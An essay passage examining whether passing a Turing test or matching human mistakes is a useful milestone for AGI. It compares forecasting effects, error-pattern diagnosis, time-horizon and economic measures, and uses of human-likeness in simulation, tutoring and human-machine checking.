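Some forecasters expect a machine to pass a Turing test shortly before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work. On Metaculus, 41 forecasters put the typical delay between a "silver" Turing test and AGI at 1.33 years. This result may partly follow from how people define AGI, which would make it weaker evidence that the test is a good milestone. Sempere wrote in response to a forecasting question that required an AGI to pass an adversarial Turing test against someone in the top 5% of people, with experts to help. Under a definition that includes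 a hard Turing test, AGI cannot arrive before a machine passes it.

Requiring human-likeness in a definition of AGI can also delay the forecast date when progress is fast. Suppose a definition requires a system to pass three exams and a Turing test, and forecasters expect the exams to fall in 2027 and the Turing test in 2029. Their AGI date is then 2029. If models pass all three exams a year early, that date does not change. If forecasters also come to expect the Turing test in 2030, the date becomes a year later despite the good exam results.

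The same mechanism might explain why Metaculus's date for the first "weakly general" AI moved later while models improved on benchmarks. But the forecast gives one date for a definition with several conditions, so it does not show which condition forecasters expect to be met last. They may also have changed their minds about how strictly the site will apply the rules. Separate forecasts for each condition would make the cause much easier to find.

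### Using mistakes to predict failures

Human-likeness may still be useful for diagnosis, because a system's mistakes can show how it solves a task. On a subtraction test where half the questions require borrowing, a pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column gets that half wrong and scores 50%. A second pupil who knows the method but slips at random on half the questions also scores 50%.

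On a new test where every question requires borrowing, the first pupil will score 0% and the second about 50%. A teacher could have predicted this from their earlier mistakes, but not from their scores alone. A teacher who had spotted the first pupil's rule could even predict the exact wrong answers, such as 226 for 341 − 127 (the right answer is 214).

Image recognition offers the best evidence that something similar is true of machines. A network that recognises a fish by the watermark on the photograph will probably fail when the watermark is missing, however well it scored before. The harmonised networks also responded more like people to images altered to fool them, which suggests that changing how a network solves a task changes how it behaves on new images.

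But a machine can cope with new situations without making human mistakes. Noisy Student outperformed people on unfamiliar, altered images even though it didn't make human-like mistakes. Two different methods can also be equally reliable in every situation, as different sorting programs are.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* gives a more general reason for caution by rejecting what it calls the linear model, which ranks all intelligent beings on a single scale. If AI's strengths and weaknesses differ greatly from people's, even an extremely capable system will sometimes fail at something that looks obvious. Such a failure alone does not show that the system lacks general intelligence, and an excellent score on an IQ test does not show that it can do other things well.

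A single strange mistake is weak evidence, but a regular pattern of mistakes can be very informative. Someone who understands the pattern can use it to predict failures, even if people don't make the same mistakes. For example, a language model that tends to choose answer C on multiple-choice questions is unlike most people, but anyone who knows about this tendency can predict many of its errors.

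One practical advantage of human-like patterns of error is that people already know a lot about them. Teachers know where pupils go wrong, and editors know which typing errors to look for. They would have to test an unfamiliar kind of system to find its weak points.

### Measures that ignore human-likeness

Many researchers prefer to measure what a system can do rather than how closely it resembles people. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a range of tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts systems into unfamiliar games without instructions. It comes closer to the abilities that French thought researchers should study instead of imitation, such as learning, generalising and making analogies.

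Both measures use people as a standard of difficulty, but a system gains nothing by copying human mistakes. Forecasters have also suggested measures of AI's effect on the world, such as economic growth or the first year in which world energy use exceeds that of every previous year by at least 30%.

| Measure | Best result | Can a system gain by surpassing people? | Are its kinds of mistakes measured? |
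|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Judges can only guess | No | Only if judges notice them |
| Error consistency with people | Right and wrong on the same items as people | No | Yes, by which items it misses |
| Time horizon | No upper limit in principle | Yes | No |
| Economic growth or energy use | No upper limit in principle | Yes | No |

The second and third columns show why a Turing test cannot track progress for long. A machine that behaves exactly like a person already has the best possible score, so further improvement can only leave the score unchanged or lower it. A time horizon can keep rising after a model overtakes people, at least until researchers run out of long enough tasks.

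Economic measures are closest to what Sempere cares about, and forecasters can check them against official statistics. But they lag, because firms need time to adopt a new system. A very capable one could exist for years before it noticeably affected growth, and someone worried about the dangers of AI would want an earlier warning.

Capability measures also miss differences that matter to users. Suppose two models each complete half of a set of one-hour tasks. When the first fails, it stops and reports the problem, while the second hands over finished work that contains a mistake. They have the same time horizon, but the second needs much more supervision. A record of how each model fails would therefore be useful alongside its score, whether or not the model fails as people do.

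### Simulation, teaching and teamwork

Human-likeness may still be a useful goal even if it is a poor milestone. Rapaport (2025) argues that whether a model passes a Turing test is irrelevant to the social and moral problems of taking its output at face value. The test result is also a poor guide to whether a model suits a particular job. Knowing which level of matching a model reaches is more helpful, because different jobs require different levels.

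Simulations of people are meant to be human-like, but different uses need different kinds of likeness. A psychiatrist practising on a simulated patient may need only one who is believable and consistent, so GPT-4.5's performance with a persona prompt is encouraging for that use. It is nearly irrelevant to a government that tries out a policy on simulated citizens, because the government needs the right spread of opinions and doesn't need any of the citizens to be convincing in conversation.

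Simulating a pupil and tutoring one require different abilities. A simulated pupil must keep making mistakes until the teacher deals with their cause. A tutor should give correct answers and work out which misconception led to a pupil's wrong one. A model could therefore tutor well without being able to simulate a pupil. Several of the models Do and colleagues tested could explain a misconception but not keep to it.

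When people and machines work together, human-like mistakes can do real harm. Suppose a person and a machine each check the same documents, and each gives the right verdict 90% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the documents. If their error consistency is 0.5, the machine in effect copies half of the person's verdicts and reaches the rest independently, so the share on which both are wrong is

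0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.055

The more human-like machine is equally accurate, but more than five times as many documents get past both checkers.

People also will not know when to check the work of a partner whose mistakes are completely unfamiliar. The ideal partner would predict which mistakes people are likely to make without making them itself. A chess coach needs both abilities, and existing programs already provide them separately. Maia can estimate which bad moves will tempt a player of a given rating, and Stockfish can show why they are bad.
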